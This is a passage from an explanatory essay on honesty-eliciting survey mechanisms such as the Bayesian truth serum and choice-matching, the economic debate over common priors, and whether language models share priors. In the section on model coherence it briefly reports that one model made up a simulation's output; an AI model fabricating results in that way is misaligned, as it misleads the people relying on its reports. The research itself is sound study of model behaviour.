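The payment applies only if every possible answer appears at least once among the other reporters' answers. Otherwise she receives zero. Her own answer cannot affect whether this condition holds, so the condition gives her no reason to lie. It also weakens the equilibria in which nobody looks, because if everyone says "high", everyone receives zero and nobody has a strict reason to say "high". Swapping the labels remains an equilibrium, but it pays no more than honesty.

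The guarantee rests on four assumptions.

1. *Common prior.* The reporters share a prior over everyone's signals. The designer need not know it.
2. *Non-degeneracy.* Each reporter thinks it possible that every answer is some other reporter's honest answer. This rules out continuous scales, and the scheme needs at least two more reporters than there are answers.
3. *Stochastic relevance.* Reporters with different signals expect different shares.
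4. *Impersonal updating.* Reporters with the same signal expect the same shares.

For the proof, suppose the others are honest. By the fourth assumption, everyone who shares the reporter's signal has made the prediction she would make. By the third, everyone with a different signal has made a different prediction. The scoring rule is strictly proper, so she expects her own prediction to score highest, and answering honestly places her with the people who made it. This closely resembles the proof for peer prediction, except that honest peers supply the forecasts, whereas in peer prediction the designer calculates them.

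The scheme needs predictions from only some of the reporters who give each answer. The rest can answer just the first question and receive S̄.

### When the two assumptions about signals hold

Cvitanić and colleagues consider stochastic relevance a mild assumption, and psychologists have long found that people's own characteristics correlate strongly with their estimates of how common those characteristics are. The assumption can fail when everyone knows the distribution. For example, being a woman tells a respondent nothing new about the share of women. For such cases, Cvitanić and colleagues suggest combining the question with one whose answer is less well known, such as which drink the respondent prefers, and asking respondents to predict how common each combination of answers is.

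Their online appendix shows exactly when the condition fails if signals are independent given the state. Let Ωₖ be the unknown population share of answer k. A reporter with signal k expects answer i to have the share E[ΩᵢΩₖ]/E[Ωₖ]. If signals k and j led to the same expectations about every answer, then setting i = k and i = j would give

E[Ωₖ²] E[Ωⱼ²] = (E[ΩₖΩⱼ])².

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this happens only if Ωₖ is a fixed multiple of Ωⱼ. So the condition fails for two answers only if the reporters know in advance the exact ratio between the numbers of people who hold them. (The rule that every answer needs a taker adds only minor requirements.)

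Impersonal updating is much more demanding, and Cvitanić and colleagues accept that it will not hold exactly, since people who give the same answer often make different predictions. They also describe how differences in expertise can give respondents a reason to lie. In a survey about occupations, a respondent might claim to be a labour economist because she expects labour economists to predict the distribution of jobs best. Her payment would then depend partly on their predictions instead of those of people in her real occupation.

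### Beliefs that cluster by answer

Choice-matching does not need identical predictions. With the logarithmic rule, Cvitanić and colleagues replace impersonal updating with the weaker condition that the relative entropy (Kullback–Leibler divergence) between two people's predictions must be smaller when they have the same signal than when they have different signals. Here, the divergence is how much lower a reporter expects another person's prediction to score than her own. She wants to join the group with the smaller average divergence from her own belief, so she is honest if that group gave her true answer.

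Here are two reporters whose true answer is yes.

| She expects yes from | Other yes-sayers predict | No-sayers predict | Divergence from yes-sayers | Divergence from no-sayers | Her best answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70% | 40% | 0.023 | 0.081 | Yes |
| 30% | 60% | 40% | 0.184 | 0.022 | No |

The reporter in the top row disagrees with the other yes-sayers, but she disagrees more with the no-sayers, so she still does better by answering honestly. The reporter in the bottom row is much like the one for whom the Bayesian truth serum failed. Her initial estimate was so low that even after her own yes, she expects fewer people to say yes than the no-sayers do.

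### How much disagreement the serums allow

The camera example allows a comparison with peer prediction. Suppose all the other buyers are honest and have a prior of 0.7. The scored buyer knows this and agrees with them about the signal chances of 0.8 and 0.1, but she has a different prior. With many buyers, or with just Ben and Cal for the Robust Bayesian Truth Serum, she is honest after either signal if her prior lies in the following range.

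| Mechanism | Priors at which she is honest |
|---|---|
| Peer prediction, logarithmic rule | 0.19 to 0.90 |
| Bayesian truth serum | 0.27 to 0.93 |
| Robust Bayesian Truth Serum | 0.23 to 0.91 |
| Choice-matching, logarithmic rule | 0.19 to 0.90 |

In every row, the odds at the top are still 36 times the odds at the bottom, so asking for predictions does not widen the range. The serums centre the range on the other buyers' prior instead of the designer's. This helps a designer who does not know the buyers' prior, but it does not help a buyer whose prior differs from the others'.

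An optimist's prediction shows that she is an optimist, but these serums score it separately and do not use it to interpret her answer. The divergence-based serum, a relative of choice-matching, does link the two reports and was intended for private priors. Economists disagree about whether people with different information should still be modelled as having started from one prior.

### What experiments on people have tested

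A reporter also has to believe that honesty is the best strategy, which is not obvious from the formula of the Bayesian truth serum. Prelec suggested that researchers leave the formula unexplained and simply assure people that they will score best by telling the truth. Lehmann calls this the intimidation method, and nearly all the evidence on the serum from human subjects concerns this method.

The assurance seems to work. Lehmann describes an experiment by Weaver and Prelec in which people who actually had to give up the money donated 44% of their earnings. People who only had to say what they would donate said 77%, and those who also received the assurance said 47%. In a vote on giving to a public good, Barrage and Lee found that 40% voted yes when the donation was real and 81% when it was hypothetical. The assurance lowered the hypothetical figure to 66%. But Baillon, Bleichrodt and Granic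 found no difference in answers between the assurance and a flat fee on questions about health, well-being and knowledge of languages.

None of this depends on the formula, since people who never see it would presumably respond the same way to any other, or to none. The assurance may also be false. Honesty has the highest expected score only if the others are honest and the assumptions hold, and researchers cannot promise either. John, Loewenstein and Prelec used the serum in a survey of psychologists about questionable research practices, which also asked how many offenders would admit to theirs. As Lehmann notes, this means the researchers expected some respondents to lie, and if some do, the serum no longer guarantees that honesty is best.

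A few experiments come closer to testing the payments themselves. In one, Weaver and Prelec asked people whether they recognised various names, some of them invented. They gave no assurance but showed people their scores after each question. People claimed to recognise fewer invented names as the survey went on, which suggests that they learned from the scores.

Peer prediction did worse in an experiment by Gao and colleagues, who had online workers repeatedly play a simple version with the possible earnings shown on the screen. The players soon coordinated on dishonest reports that paid more, and a control group on a flat fee was more truthful. However, the design favoured the flat fee, because the players received their signals without effort and had many rounds to learn to coordinate.

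Payments may help most by encouraging effort. Baillon, Peker and van der Zee tested peer betting, a related mechanism in which people bet on how others will answer, and explained the rewards in full to respondents. Respondents guessed which of two boxes of marbles was the right one, and could do an extra unpaid task to draw a marble from it. They did this task most often when they bet on the actual box, less often under peer betting, and least often for a flat fee.

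The Robust Bayesian Truth Serum has also been used outside the laboratory. Rigol, Hussam and Roth used it in a survey of small business owners to find out which of their peers were the most able, according to *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs* (Chen, Mueller-Frank and Pai, 2026).

### Do respondents share a prior?

Lehmann reports that in public datasets from studies of this kind, people often have very different priors about the quantity in question. A serum collects both an answer and a prediction from each person, which makes this testable. Under a common prior and impersonal updating, two people give the same answer if and only if they make the same prediction. Lehmann found no study using the Bayesian truth serum that had reported such a check.

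Almost any real survey would fail the exact version. A more useful test, based on the clustering condition, is whether predictions are closer together among people who gave the same answer than between people who gave different answers. This test is not conclusive, because people who lied about their answers are in the wrong groups, but a designer who finds no clustering has little reason to expect choice-matching to reward honesty. Designers can run the same test on AI models that report both an answer and a prediction.

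### A field test in Warsaw

Choice-matching can use any second task, not only a prediction, provided that people make the same choice in it if and only if they have the same honest answer to the first question. Cvitanić and colleagues suggest, for instance, that a company testing a new product could let each respondent pick a favourite from its existing products. The respondent would then receive either their own pick or the pick of someone who gave the new product the same rating.

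Zawojska and Krawczyk (2026), in *Choice-matching for incentive-compatible elicitation of stated preferences*, tried this version on Warsaw residents aged forty or under. Each respondent first divided 1,000 zloty (about €220) between herself and a foundation that plants forests, knowing that the researchers would draw three respondents and carry out their choices. She then stated the most extra tax she would pay each year for five years to fund solar panels in the city's public spaces. No payment depended directly on this second answer.

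Roughly half the sample also learned that the researchers would draw three more people. Each would give the foundation the average amount chosen by others who had stated a similar value for the solar panels. Someone who overstated how much she valued the panels would be grouped with presumably generous people, and might have to give more than she wanted.

Among the 195 respondents analysed, the average stated value was 300 zloty with choice-matching and 198 without (p = 0.006 for the difference between the distributions). The medians were closer, at 120 and 100.

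The incentive works only if people expect those who value the solar panels as they do to make similar choices about the forest. The actual link was weak, with a rank correlation of 0.145 across the whole sample and 0.194 in the choice-matching group. Zawojska and Krawczyk asked 166 other people from the same panel what relationship they would expect. Depending on how much the researchers had explained, 50% or 54% expected people who gave more to the forest to offer more for the panels, and 29% or 25% expected the opposite. The incentive encourages people who expect the opposite to misreport. For example, a generous forest donor among them does best by understating the value of the panels. The rest expected no relationship and had no incentive either way.

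Lehmann, reviewing an earlier version of the study, found another loophole. A respondent who wants the foundation to receive as much as possible could state a low value for the panels, make a large contribution to raise the low group's average, and later donate whatever money she received.

Nobody knows what the respondents would have paid, so the higher figure does not necessarily reflect more honest answers. Hypothetical questions usually produce amounts that are too high, so an increase looks suspicious. Zawojska and Krawczyk reply that people may also understate their value when they can name any sum, for example if they think the answer will set their own tax. They add that Vossler and Holladay also found higher values in 2018 with a different incentive for honesty.

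But the choice-matching group had also read a longer text, with examples of why honesty was in their interest, so the text alone might have changed their answers. Only 58% of this group said they had definitely understood the instructions, compared with 81% of the others. Lehmann concludes that the study is not evidence for or against choice-matching.

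## The dispute in economics over common priors

John Harsanyi, who in 1967 and 1968 worked out how to analyse games whose players know different things, argued that rational people who had always received exactly the same information would hold the same probabilities. On this view, if two buyers read the same reviews of a camera and one still expects more of it than the other does, one of them must know something that the other does not. Economists call this the Harsanyi doctrine, and it is the main philosophical argument for a common prior.

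The doctrine was also convenient. Hédoin (2016) explains in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory* that it lets a theorist add Nature as an extra player, which gives each of the others private information drawn at random from a distribution they all know. So many papers used the idea that Aumann (1987) joked in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* that citing them all would make the references longer than the text. Hellman (2007) thought this was still true twenty years later, in *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors*.

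### Why people with one prior cannot agree to disagree

Aumann (1976) proved the best-known consequence of a common prior in *Agreeing to Disagree*. If two people have the same prior, and their posterior probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those probabilities are equal, even if the two people have different evidence.

Two people with a common prior can know each other's probabilities for an event and still disagree. In an example of Aumann's, four situations, a, b, c and d, are equally likely, and the event happens in a and d. Ann can tell only whether the situation is one of a and b or one of c and d. Ben can tell only whether it is d. If the true situation is a, Ann's probability is 1/2 and Ben's is 1/3. Ann knows Ben's probability because she can rule out d, and Ben knows Ann's because hers is 1/2 in every situation.

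| | What they cannot rule out | Probability of the event |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | a, b | 1/2 |
| Ben | a, b, c | 1/3 |

Ann and Ben disagree even though each knows the other's probability. Ann knows that Ben's is 1/3 because it would be 1/3 in both a and b, and Ben knows that Ann's is 1/2 because it is 1/2 in every situation. But the two probabilities are not common knowledge, because Ben thinks the situation may be c, and in c Ann would not know whether Ben's probability was 1/3 or 1.

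Ben now announces his probability, 1/3, which rules out d. If the situation were c, Ann would then be sure that the event had not happened and would announce 0. She announces 1/2, which rules out c. That leaves Ben with a and b, so his probability also becomes 1/2.

The proof for any event E is short.

1. Let P be the smallest event that is common knowledge. (In the example, P is "a or b" once both have spoken.)
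2. P consists of one or more of the sets of situations that Ann cannot tell apart. Her probability of E must have the same value, x, in each of these sets, or it would not be common knowledge.
3. If each part of P gives E the probability x, so does the whole. Therefore x = p(E | P).
4. The same reasoning for Ben's probability, y, gives y = p(E | P), so x = y. *This line uses the common prior: p has to be the same function for both.*

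Agreement need not bring people closer to the truth. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Bonanno and Nehring (1997) describe two scientists who both initially assign 75% probability to a false proposition, run different experiments, and exchange estimates until they agree on 78%.

Under the theorem, buyers with a common prior can still make different predictions when they answer separately. The truth serums rely on such differences, so they work best with reporters who share a prior and have not yet conferred.

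### Rationality, experience and discipline

Aumann conceded that his agreement theorem might count as evidence against Harsanyi's case for common priors, since people who respect each other's opinions do strongly disagree about probabilities. He added that they may suspect each other of bias. In *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, Morris (1995) argued against common priors because apparently rational people often disagree in public, and an assumption that rules this out will miss important features of the world.

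Morris also asked why economists accept that tastes differ from person to person but not that prior probabilities do. In Leonard Savage's standard theory of rational choice, a person's choices reveal both her utilities and her probabilities, and the theory doesn't require either to match anyone else's. A buyer with a prior of 0.95 and her neighbour with a prior of 0.10 can both satisfy every axiom.

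Harsanyi replied that rationality requires more than Savage's axioms, and proposed criteria such as simplicity for finding the one correct prior. Hédoin objects that these criteria cannot work for social events. When Ann predicts what Ben will do, the probability depends on what Ben believes, so she should use Harsanyi's criteria only if she expects him to use them too. This objection applies directly to the predictions that respondents make under truth serums.

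A more practical defence is that long shared experience gradually removes differences in priors. Morris (1995), in *Speculative Investor Behavior and Learning*, answers that these differences can cause a large bubble before they disappear, because traders who are still learning about an asset will each pay extra for the chance of reselling it to someone more optimistic. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2006), in *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World*, question whether learning ends in agreement when people are unsure how to interpret what they see. For example, a long record of 60% high ratings may mean a good camera with fussy buyers or a poor one with lenient buyers. If both explanations fit equally well, more ratings will never show which is right. This particular disagreement would not cause problems for a truth serum, because both sides would predict that 60% of future ratings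 will be high.

Shared experience can also give someone a reason to lie under a truth serum. Suppose one buyer has a prior of 0.875 on the good design and all the others have 0.7. Under choice-matching with the logarithmic rule, she is honest after either signal. Then everyone reads two public reports, both "high" and both known to be honest. The others' probability of a good design rises to 0.993 and hers to 0.998, so they almost agree. But if her own pictures then turn out blurry, she does better by saying "high" than by reporting honestly.

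This happens because the public reports multiply everyone's odds by the same factor, 64, so her odds stay at three times the others'. The reports also shrink the effect of a private signal. The others now predict 0.80 after a high signal and 0.78 after a low one, and she switches answers at 0.790. Her own belief after a low signal is 0.793, which is above that point, so she does not switch. Experience with *other* cameras would help, because all the buyers could learn from it how often a new design is good without learning about this one.

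The last defence of common priors is that without them, a theorist could explain anything by choosing the right prior for each person. Fey and Ramsay (2005), in *The Common Priors Assumption*, make this case about theories of war. They argue that explaining a war by saying that two countries had different priors is no better than saying that nations fight because they like to. They would instead treat the countries' histories, advisers and world views as part of their information, and they show that this leaves plenty of room for disagreement. In one of their examples, two countries with a common prior both give a probability of 1/3 to the same victory. Both then learn the same fact, and one moves to 1/2 while the other stays at 1/3.

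Fey and Ramsay report that Morris accepts that common priors let economists isolate the effects of information, but denies that every question in economics is about information. Hellman took up Morris's point that dropping the assumption does not make everything possible. He proved that when two people's estimates of a quantity are common knowledge, the gap between the estimates equals a measure of how far apart their priors are on that quantity. When the measure is zero, the result is Aumann's theorem. The discipline that common priors impose on models is a reason for theorists to assume them, but it gives someone who pays for reports no evidence that the reporters share a prior.

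### Was there ever a prior stage?

Gul (1998), in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, raised the more basic objection that it may be unclear what the prior *is*. He distinguished two ways of reading the models.

On one reading, the prior is literally what people believed at some earlier time, before they received their information. There is then no reason why they should have believed the same thing. In Hellman's summary of a common form of this complaint, people were never all in the same state of information, since they receive different sensory data from birth.

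The other reading starts from people's current beliefs, including their beliefs about one another's beliefs. The prior is then only a way to write those beliefs down, and Gul argues that an assumption about it has no clear meaning.

Aumann replied in the same year. According to Hédoin, he argued that the prior stage can be hypothetical, like the artificial situations in any system of axioms. Aumann proved that if people with the same information always have the same probabilities, and everyone updates by Bayes' rule, then they have a common prior. If they disagreed at a real earlier stage, they already had different information by then, and they would have agreed at a hypothetical stage before it. Hédoin calls this defence tautological because its premise, that equal information gives equal probabilities, is already the Harsanyi doctrine. That seems right, so the proof shows what accepting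 the doctrine implies but will not persuade anyone who doubts it.

The literal reading makes more sense for a truth serum than for economics as a whole, because a shop could ask a buyer what she expects of a camera before she opens the box. But by then she has owned other cameras and heard other people's stories, so buyers don't have the equal information that the doctrine requires. If the prior is moved back to a moment of equal information, her whole history becomes part of her signal, while the shop still asks only whether the pictures are good.

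### A test by betting

Part of Gul's objection has a mathematical answer. Several economists proved in the mid-1990s that present beliefs alone determine whether a common prior exists. With finitely many possible situations, people's beliefs fit a common prior exactly when there is no zero-sum bet for which it is common knowledge that everyone expects to gain.

Suppose Ann thinks the probability that Cal's camera takes good pictures is 0.8, Ben thinks it is 0.3, and both numbers are common knowledge. Ben sells Ann a ticket for 0.55 that pays 1 if the pictures are good. Ann expects to gain 0.8 − 0.55 = 0.25, and Ben expects to gain 0.55 − 0.3 = 0.25. No common prior can produce these beliefs. Averaged over a common prior, both gains would have to be positive, but they must also add up to zero because Ben loses whatever Ann wins.

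The converse, that a suitable bet always exists when there is no common prior, can be shown geometrically. According to *Common Priors and Markov Chains* (Samet, 1996), the priors that fit Ann's beliefs are all the weighted averages of the beliefs she might hold after different signals. These priors form a convex set, and so do Ben's. If there is no common prior, the two sets do not overlap, so a flat surface separates them and gives the terms of the bet. In the example, each set is a single number, and any price between 0.3 and 0.8 separates them.

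Two people can give different probabilities and still pass the test. In the original camera example, the common prior is 0.7. Ann gets a high signal and gives a probability of 0.76 that Cal will like his pictures, while Ben gets a low signal and gives 0.34. Based on their own signals alone, Ann would buy at 0.55 and Ben would sell. But when Ann offers to buy, Ben infers that her signal was high. Using both signals, he raises his probability to 0.66 and no longer wants to sell at that price.

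Samet found another test that needs only present beliefs. Ann gives her probability that Cal will say "high". Ben then says what number he expects from her, Ann says what she expects Ben's reply to be, and so on. In the camera example, Ann's first number is 0.76 or 0.34, depending on her signal. Ben's is 0.66 or 0.48, and Ann's next is 0.62 or 0.54. Whoever goes first, the numbers converge to 0.59, which was the chance of a high signal before anyone opened a box. If Ann's prior is 0.95 and Ben's is 0.7, and both know this, the chain settles at 0.75 when it starts with Ann's probability and at 0.66 when it starts with Ben's. A common prior exists exactly when, for each quantity, all such chains settle at the same number.

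Both tests are hard to run on people. Few can say what they expect someone else to expect of them. Real trading does not match the theory, which could be because traders lack a common prior, but Hellman notes that risk aversion, limited rationality and a lack of common knowledge could also explain it. But small departures from a common prior have small effects. Hellman's *Almost Common Priors* defines a distance δ from a common prior and proves that people cannot commonly know that each of them expects to gain δ times the largest stake.

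### Turning different priors into different information

A belief about the world is a first-order belief, a belief about other people's first-order beliefs is a second-order belief, and so on. In *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors*, Lipman (2003) studied finite models in which people have different priors but give zero probability to the same situations. He proved that for any such model and any number N, there is a model with a common prior that contains a situation in which everyone has the same beliefs, up to order N, as in the original model. This result at first seems to make the dispute unimportant for truth serums.

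In Lipman's example, Ann assigns probability 2/3 to an unknown quantity having a particular value, Ben assigns it 1/3, and both numbers are common knowledge. A card draw can reproduce these beliefs up to the second order. Someone draws one of eight equally likely cards, four red (R1 to R4) and four blue (B1 to B4), and tells Ann and Ben only which of these groups it is in.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
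|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's groups | R1, R2, B1 | R3, R4, B2 | B3, B4 |
| Ben's groups | R1, B1, B2 | R2, B3, B4 | R3, R4 |

Suppose the card is R1. Ann's probability of red is 2/3 and Ben's is 1/3. Ann thinks the card could be R1, R2 or B1. Ben's probability of red would be 1/3 in each case, so she is certain that it is 1/3. Ben is also certain that hers is 2/3. The mismatch begins at the third order. Ann thinks the card may be R2, in which case Ben would think it might be B3, and if it were B3, Ann would be sure that it was blue. With 2ᴺ cards of each colour, the imitation holds up to order N.

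*Approximately Common Priors* (Lipman 1995), an earlier draft, describes the common prior assumption as "essentially irrelevant" to results about a single situation that depend on finitely many orders of belief. Results about a reporter's incentives under a truth serum are of this kind. If the others are honest, her expected score depends on what she believes about their answers and predictions. Their predictions are first-order beliefs, so her beliefs about those predictions are second-order, and a common-prior model can reproduce beliefs of both orders. The serums would therefore seem not to need a common prior.

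They can't, because the matching model also reproduces the reason to lie. The reporter in the earlier example expects 30% of the others to say yes but knows that they predict 50%, so she gains by hiding her own yes from the Bayesian truth serum. In the matching model she has the same beliefs about the others' answers and predictions, so she gains just as much by lying.

The matching model has a common prior, but it violates impersonal updating, another assumption behind the serum's guarantee. The optimist with blurry pictures predicts that 67% of buyers will say "high", while the other buyers with blurry pictures predict 34%. Every matching model preserves these first-order beliefs, so people with the same answer still make different predictions. In the model, the difference now comes from extra information, as it did in the card example with Ann and Ben. If "signal" meant all of a buyer's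 information, impersonal updating would hold again, but "high" or "low" would no longer fully report her signal.

Lipman's result also limits what a survey can show. When respondents seem to have very different priors, as Lehmann reported, a defender of Harsanyi can reply that they had different information. No finite set of answers and predictions will prove the defender wrong, as long as nobody rules out what somebody else thinks possible. A survey can, however, refute the combination of a common prior and impersonal updating that the serums require.

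### Where a prior comes from

Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, gave a new argument for common priors. If you learned that someone had put a probe into your brain a few minutes ago and changed your prior at random, you would probably want to undo the change. So some origins of a prior make it less reasonable to keep, and a rational person's prior should be consistent with her beliefs about where it came from.

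Standard models cannot represent this, because in them everyone is certain of everyone's prior. Hanson therefore adds an earlier stage at which people do not yet know who will get which prior. Their beliefs at this stage are called pre-priors. Hanson calls a person pre-rational if her pre-prior, conditional on who got which prior, gives the same probabilities as the prior she received.

Suppose a coin toss decided whether Ann got the prior of 0.95 on the good design and Ben the prior of 0.7, or the other way round. Pre-rationality requires Ann's pre-prior to give the good design 0.95 if the coin fell one way and 0.7 if it fell the other, so she must think the toss was evidence about the camera. If she thinks the toss was unrelated to the camera, the two priors must be equal. *Why Common Priors* (Hanson 2001) states the general result that if two Bayesians believe they were just as likely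 to have received each other's priors, those priors are the same.

So to keep a different prior from Ben, Ann must believe that the process behind hers was linked to the truth in a way that Ben's was not. In a later post, *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, Hanson argues that this belief is hard to reconcile with ordinary genetic or cultural inheritance.

The argument is stronger than a bare appeal to rationality because it gives a reason against keeping an unusual prior. It does not rule out keeping one for someone who sincerely thinks her prior had better origins. It also concerns what people ought to believe. The post acknowledges that people knowingly disagree, both in the laboratory and in real life, and a truth serum can fail just as easily when an optimist is being unreasonable.

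### Sharing a prior without knowing it

Morris argued that public disagreement between rational people counts against common priors. Lederman replies, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, that Aumann's proof needs more than a common prior and commonly known probabilities. It must also be common knowledge which prior people share, that everyone updates by Bayes' rule, that anyone who knows something knows that she knows it, and that people update only on truths. Weakening any one of these assumptions can allow two people with the same prior to agree to disagree.

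In a version of Lederman's first example, a die has landed on 1. Evens learns only whether the number is in 1–2, 3–4 or 5–6. Odds learns only whether it is in 1–3 or 4–6. Both have a prior of 1/6 on each number. If the die had landed on 4, 5 or 6, Odds would instead have had a prior of 4/9 on 5 and 1/9 on each other number.

Evens and Odds consider whether the number is even. Evens always gives this a probability of 1/2, and Odds always gives it 1/3. Odds gives 1/3 even in the top half because the unusual prior makes 5 four times as likely as 4 or 6 there. Both probabilities are therefore common knowledge, even though they differ. Odds knows that Evens has the same prior, but cannot rule out a 3. If the number were 3, Evens could not rule out a 4, and if it were 4, their priors would differ.

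So Morris's examples of public disagreement do not prove that people's priors differ. But this does little to help the designer of a truth serum, because truth serums, like peer prediction, require reporters to share a prior and to expect one another to share it.

### What each side implies for a mechanism

If Harsanyi is right, a designer who finds reporters with different priors should look for the information behind the difference. The shop could show every buyer the same sales and repair records before she opens the box. Or it could ask about her past cameras and compare her only with buyers who have a similar history. That would bring impersonal updating closer to the truth, but the designer would need more reporters, and each of them would have something new to lie about. (With language models, a designer would first have to decide whether training counts as information or as part of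 the prior.)

The designer could also look for differences in priors directly, by asking unpaid trial questions and having reporters exchange predictions until nobody changes theirs. Bonanno and Nehring describe a theorem that, with finitely many possible situations, people with a common prior who revise their estimates this way end up in agreement. A remaining gap would mean that the priors differ, one of Lederman's extra conditions fails, or somebody is not being frank, and any of these would be a reason not to rely on a serum. The paid questions would have to be kept separate from the trial questions, since reporters who have already exchanged predictions have little private information left to reveal.

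If Morris and Gul are right, there may be no missing information to find, and the designer needs a mechanism that works with whatever priors people have. The literal reading of the prior suggests starting by asking each buyer for a prediction before she opens the box and again afterwards. The optimist who gets blurry pictures lowers her prediction from 0.77 to 0.67, and a pessimist with a prior of 0.10 who gets sharp ones raises hers from 0.17 to 0.43, even though the optimist's final prediction is still the higher of the two.

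## Whether language models have priors, and how far they share them

A shop that wants to learn a buyer's prior about a camera has to ask her before she opens the box, and it has only one chance. A mechanism designer can ask a language model as often as necessary, because each new conversation starts without memory of the last. The designer can ask how likely the camera is to take good pictures, then ask again in a new prompt that includes a review. It is harder to decide which of the model's many probabilities to call its prior.

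### What could count as a prior

Suppose several models read the log of a safety test and report whether the tested system behaved safely. A model's prior could be the probability of "safe" it gives before seeing the log. But if every model reads the same log, the log is public, and a model's signal has to come from its own reasoning about the log. The prior is then the probability it gives after reading the log but before reasoning about it. In *Martingale Score* (2025), for example, the prior is the belief expressed in a model's immediate answer, and the posterior is usually its belief after extended reasoning or outside evidence.

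The prior could also be over other models' answers rather than the log. Qiu and colleagues have a separate model, the expert, give the probability of one participant's answer before and after the expert sees another participant's. In their theory, a participant's signal is its "personal answer", the one it gives when it is honest. The prior is a probability distribution over everyone's personal answers, and the theory includes no state of the world. This prior matters most for a peer-based score.

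Researchers measure these probabilities in two ways. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) treats the probabilities a model assigns to a fixed set of possible answers as its belief. *BASIL* (2025), a framework for measuring how far models give in to a user's opinion, asks the model for a number and defines the model's "beliefs" as these stated estimates, without assuming that they match anything inside the model.

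Neither measure is a fixed property of a model, because the user's software can change how often the model gives each answer. Take a model that gives "yes" a probability of 60% and "no" 40%. At a temperature of 0.4 (a setting that controls how random the answers are), the software raises each probability to the power 2.5 and rescales, so the model answers "yes" 73% of the time. A peer predicting the model's answers would therefore have to predict 73%.

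Prompts also affect a model's estimates. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), Fortuna and Bertalanič asked 15 open models to estimate quantities that nobody could look up. Revised prompts reduced the average error by 0.20 orders of magnitude in the models that ran both versions. Post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, can target a model's stated probabilities directly. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) uses a proper scoring rule to reward a model's stated confidence on questions with an answer key. A designer who assumes that two models share a prior therefore has to specify the prompts, settings and model versions to which the assumption applies.

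### Are the probabilities coherent?

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested whether models' stated probabilities were consistent with one another. If a model gives 0.6 to one outcome and 0.5 to the only alternative, someone could sell it a ticket on each for 1.10 in total. Exactly one ticket would pay 1, so the model would lose 0.10 either way. A set of bets that loses money whatever happens is called a Dutch book. Filbry and colleagues looked for Dutch books in 30 scenarios based on forecasting questions about future events.

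When the models gave each probability in a separate chat, more than half the scenarios allowed a Dutch book for almost every combination of model and probability rule. When they gave all the probabilities in one chat, the rate fell to 10% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and to a single scenario for its open model Gemma 4. The models could apply the rules when they saw their earlier answers, but they had no set of probabilities that stayed stable across chats. This instability is a problem for the before-and-after comparison, which relies on fresh chats.

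Filbry and colleagues also tested whether models follow Bayes' rule. They gave each model a prior over eight invented classes of protein, the exact probabilities of every measurement, and the results of up to six experiments. Without reasoning, the models' posteriors were far off after a few experiments, but with reasoning they were almost exact. In a harder version that needed numerical simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro set up the problem correctly but made up the simulation's output. It came close to the right answer once it could run code.

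A gap between reasoning and non-reasoning models fits earlier results. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that, across five model families, larger and more capable models updated their probabilities more closely in line with Bayes' rule.

Another test can be run without knowing the correct posterior. It uses the martingale property, which is that a Bayesian's present probability equals the average of the probabilities she expects to hold later. For example, before opening the box, the buyer gives probability 0.59 to a peer's high signal. Opening it will move her to 0.76 with probability 0.59 or to 0.34 with probability 0.41, which averages to 0.59. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) tested this property on data from simple random processes, and the language models violated it. *Martingale Score* uses the same property to measure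 stubbornness, by checking whether a model's prior predicts the direction of its next change. If a model that leans towards "safe" regularly reasons its way further towards "safe", its conclusion partly repeats its prior, and a designer would be wrong to treat it as a new signal.

Within one conversation, a reasoning model is therefore reasonably close to the Bayesian reporter in the proofs. But Filbry and colleagues supplied the prior in the protein test, so the result shows that models can do the arithmetic but doesn't show that they have a prior of their own. Their other questions were about the world, whereas a truth serum depends on what a model expects other models to answer.

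### One prior or two?

Suppose model A gives the good camera design a probability of 0.95 and model B gives it 0.70. A follower of Harsanyi would say that the models share a prior and that A's training data contained something that B's did not. One honest review from a buyer with a high signal would be enough to explain the difference, since it raises 0.70 to 0.95. If the prior is instead defined as the probabilities a model assigns after training, A and B have different priors. Qiu and colleagues take this view when they say that models trained on different datasets may differ in "worldviews".

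A designer could try to tell the readings apart by showing both models the review.

| | Before the review | After, if A had already learned from it | After, if the priors differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Model B | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

If A has already taken the review into account, reading it should not change A's odds. If A started with higher odds, the review should multiply them by 8, as it does B's. A developer who knows the training data could choose suitable documents for this test. But a model may fail to recognise a document it learned from and count it twice, so a change in A's odds does not prove that the priors differ. A stronger sign would be a gap in the odds that persists after both models have read everything relevant that either learned from.

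Letting the models talk until they agree is a worse test. Fortuna and Bertalanič ran three rounds of debate within teams of copies of the same model. The spread of the answers fell by 93%, but the error the copies shared did not change. Copies that revised their answers without seeing anyone else's gained at least as much as those that debated. Models can evidently converge without passing on any useful information.

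Before training, when their weights are random numbers, language models all have the same information. Nobody can identify such a moment for people. However, a network with random weights gives no meaningful judgements about cameras, and the judgements it gives after training depend on its design and on chance as well as on its data. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, trained two copies of one model to judge responses, changing only the random seed. The correlation between the copies' errors was just 0.36 to 0.39. The seed carries no information about which response is better, so the copies judged differently despite having the same information, although the study compared votes and not probabilities.

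A truth serum's assumptions fail under either reading, since extra information from training violates impersonal updating and different priors violate the common prior assumption. The remedy depends on which reading is right, because the designer can put missing information into the prompt.

### Training in place of payment

A model has no use for money, but Qiu and colleagues describe two ways in which a score can act as an incentive. A developer can train the model on the score, or the model can know about the score and reason about how to raise it. If neither happens, the score can still be a useful measurement, but it gives the model no reason to be honest. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that, from the theory alone, one would expect the scores to work only on models trained on them.

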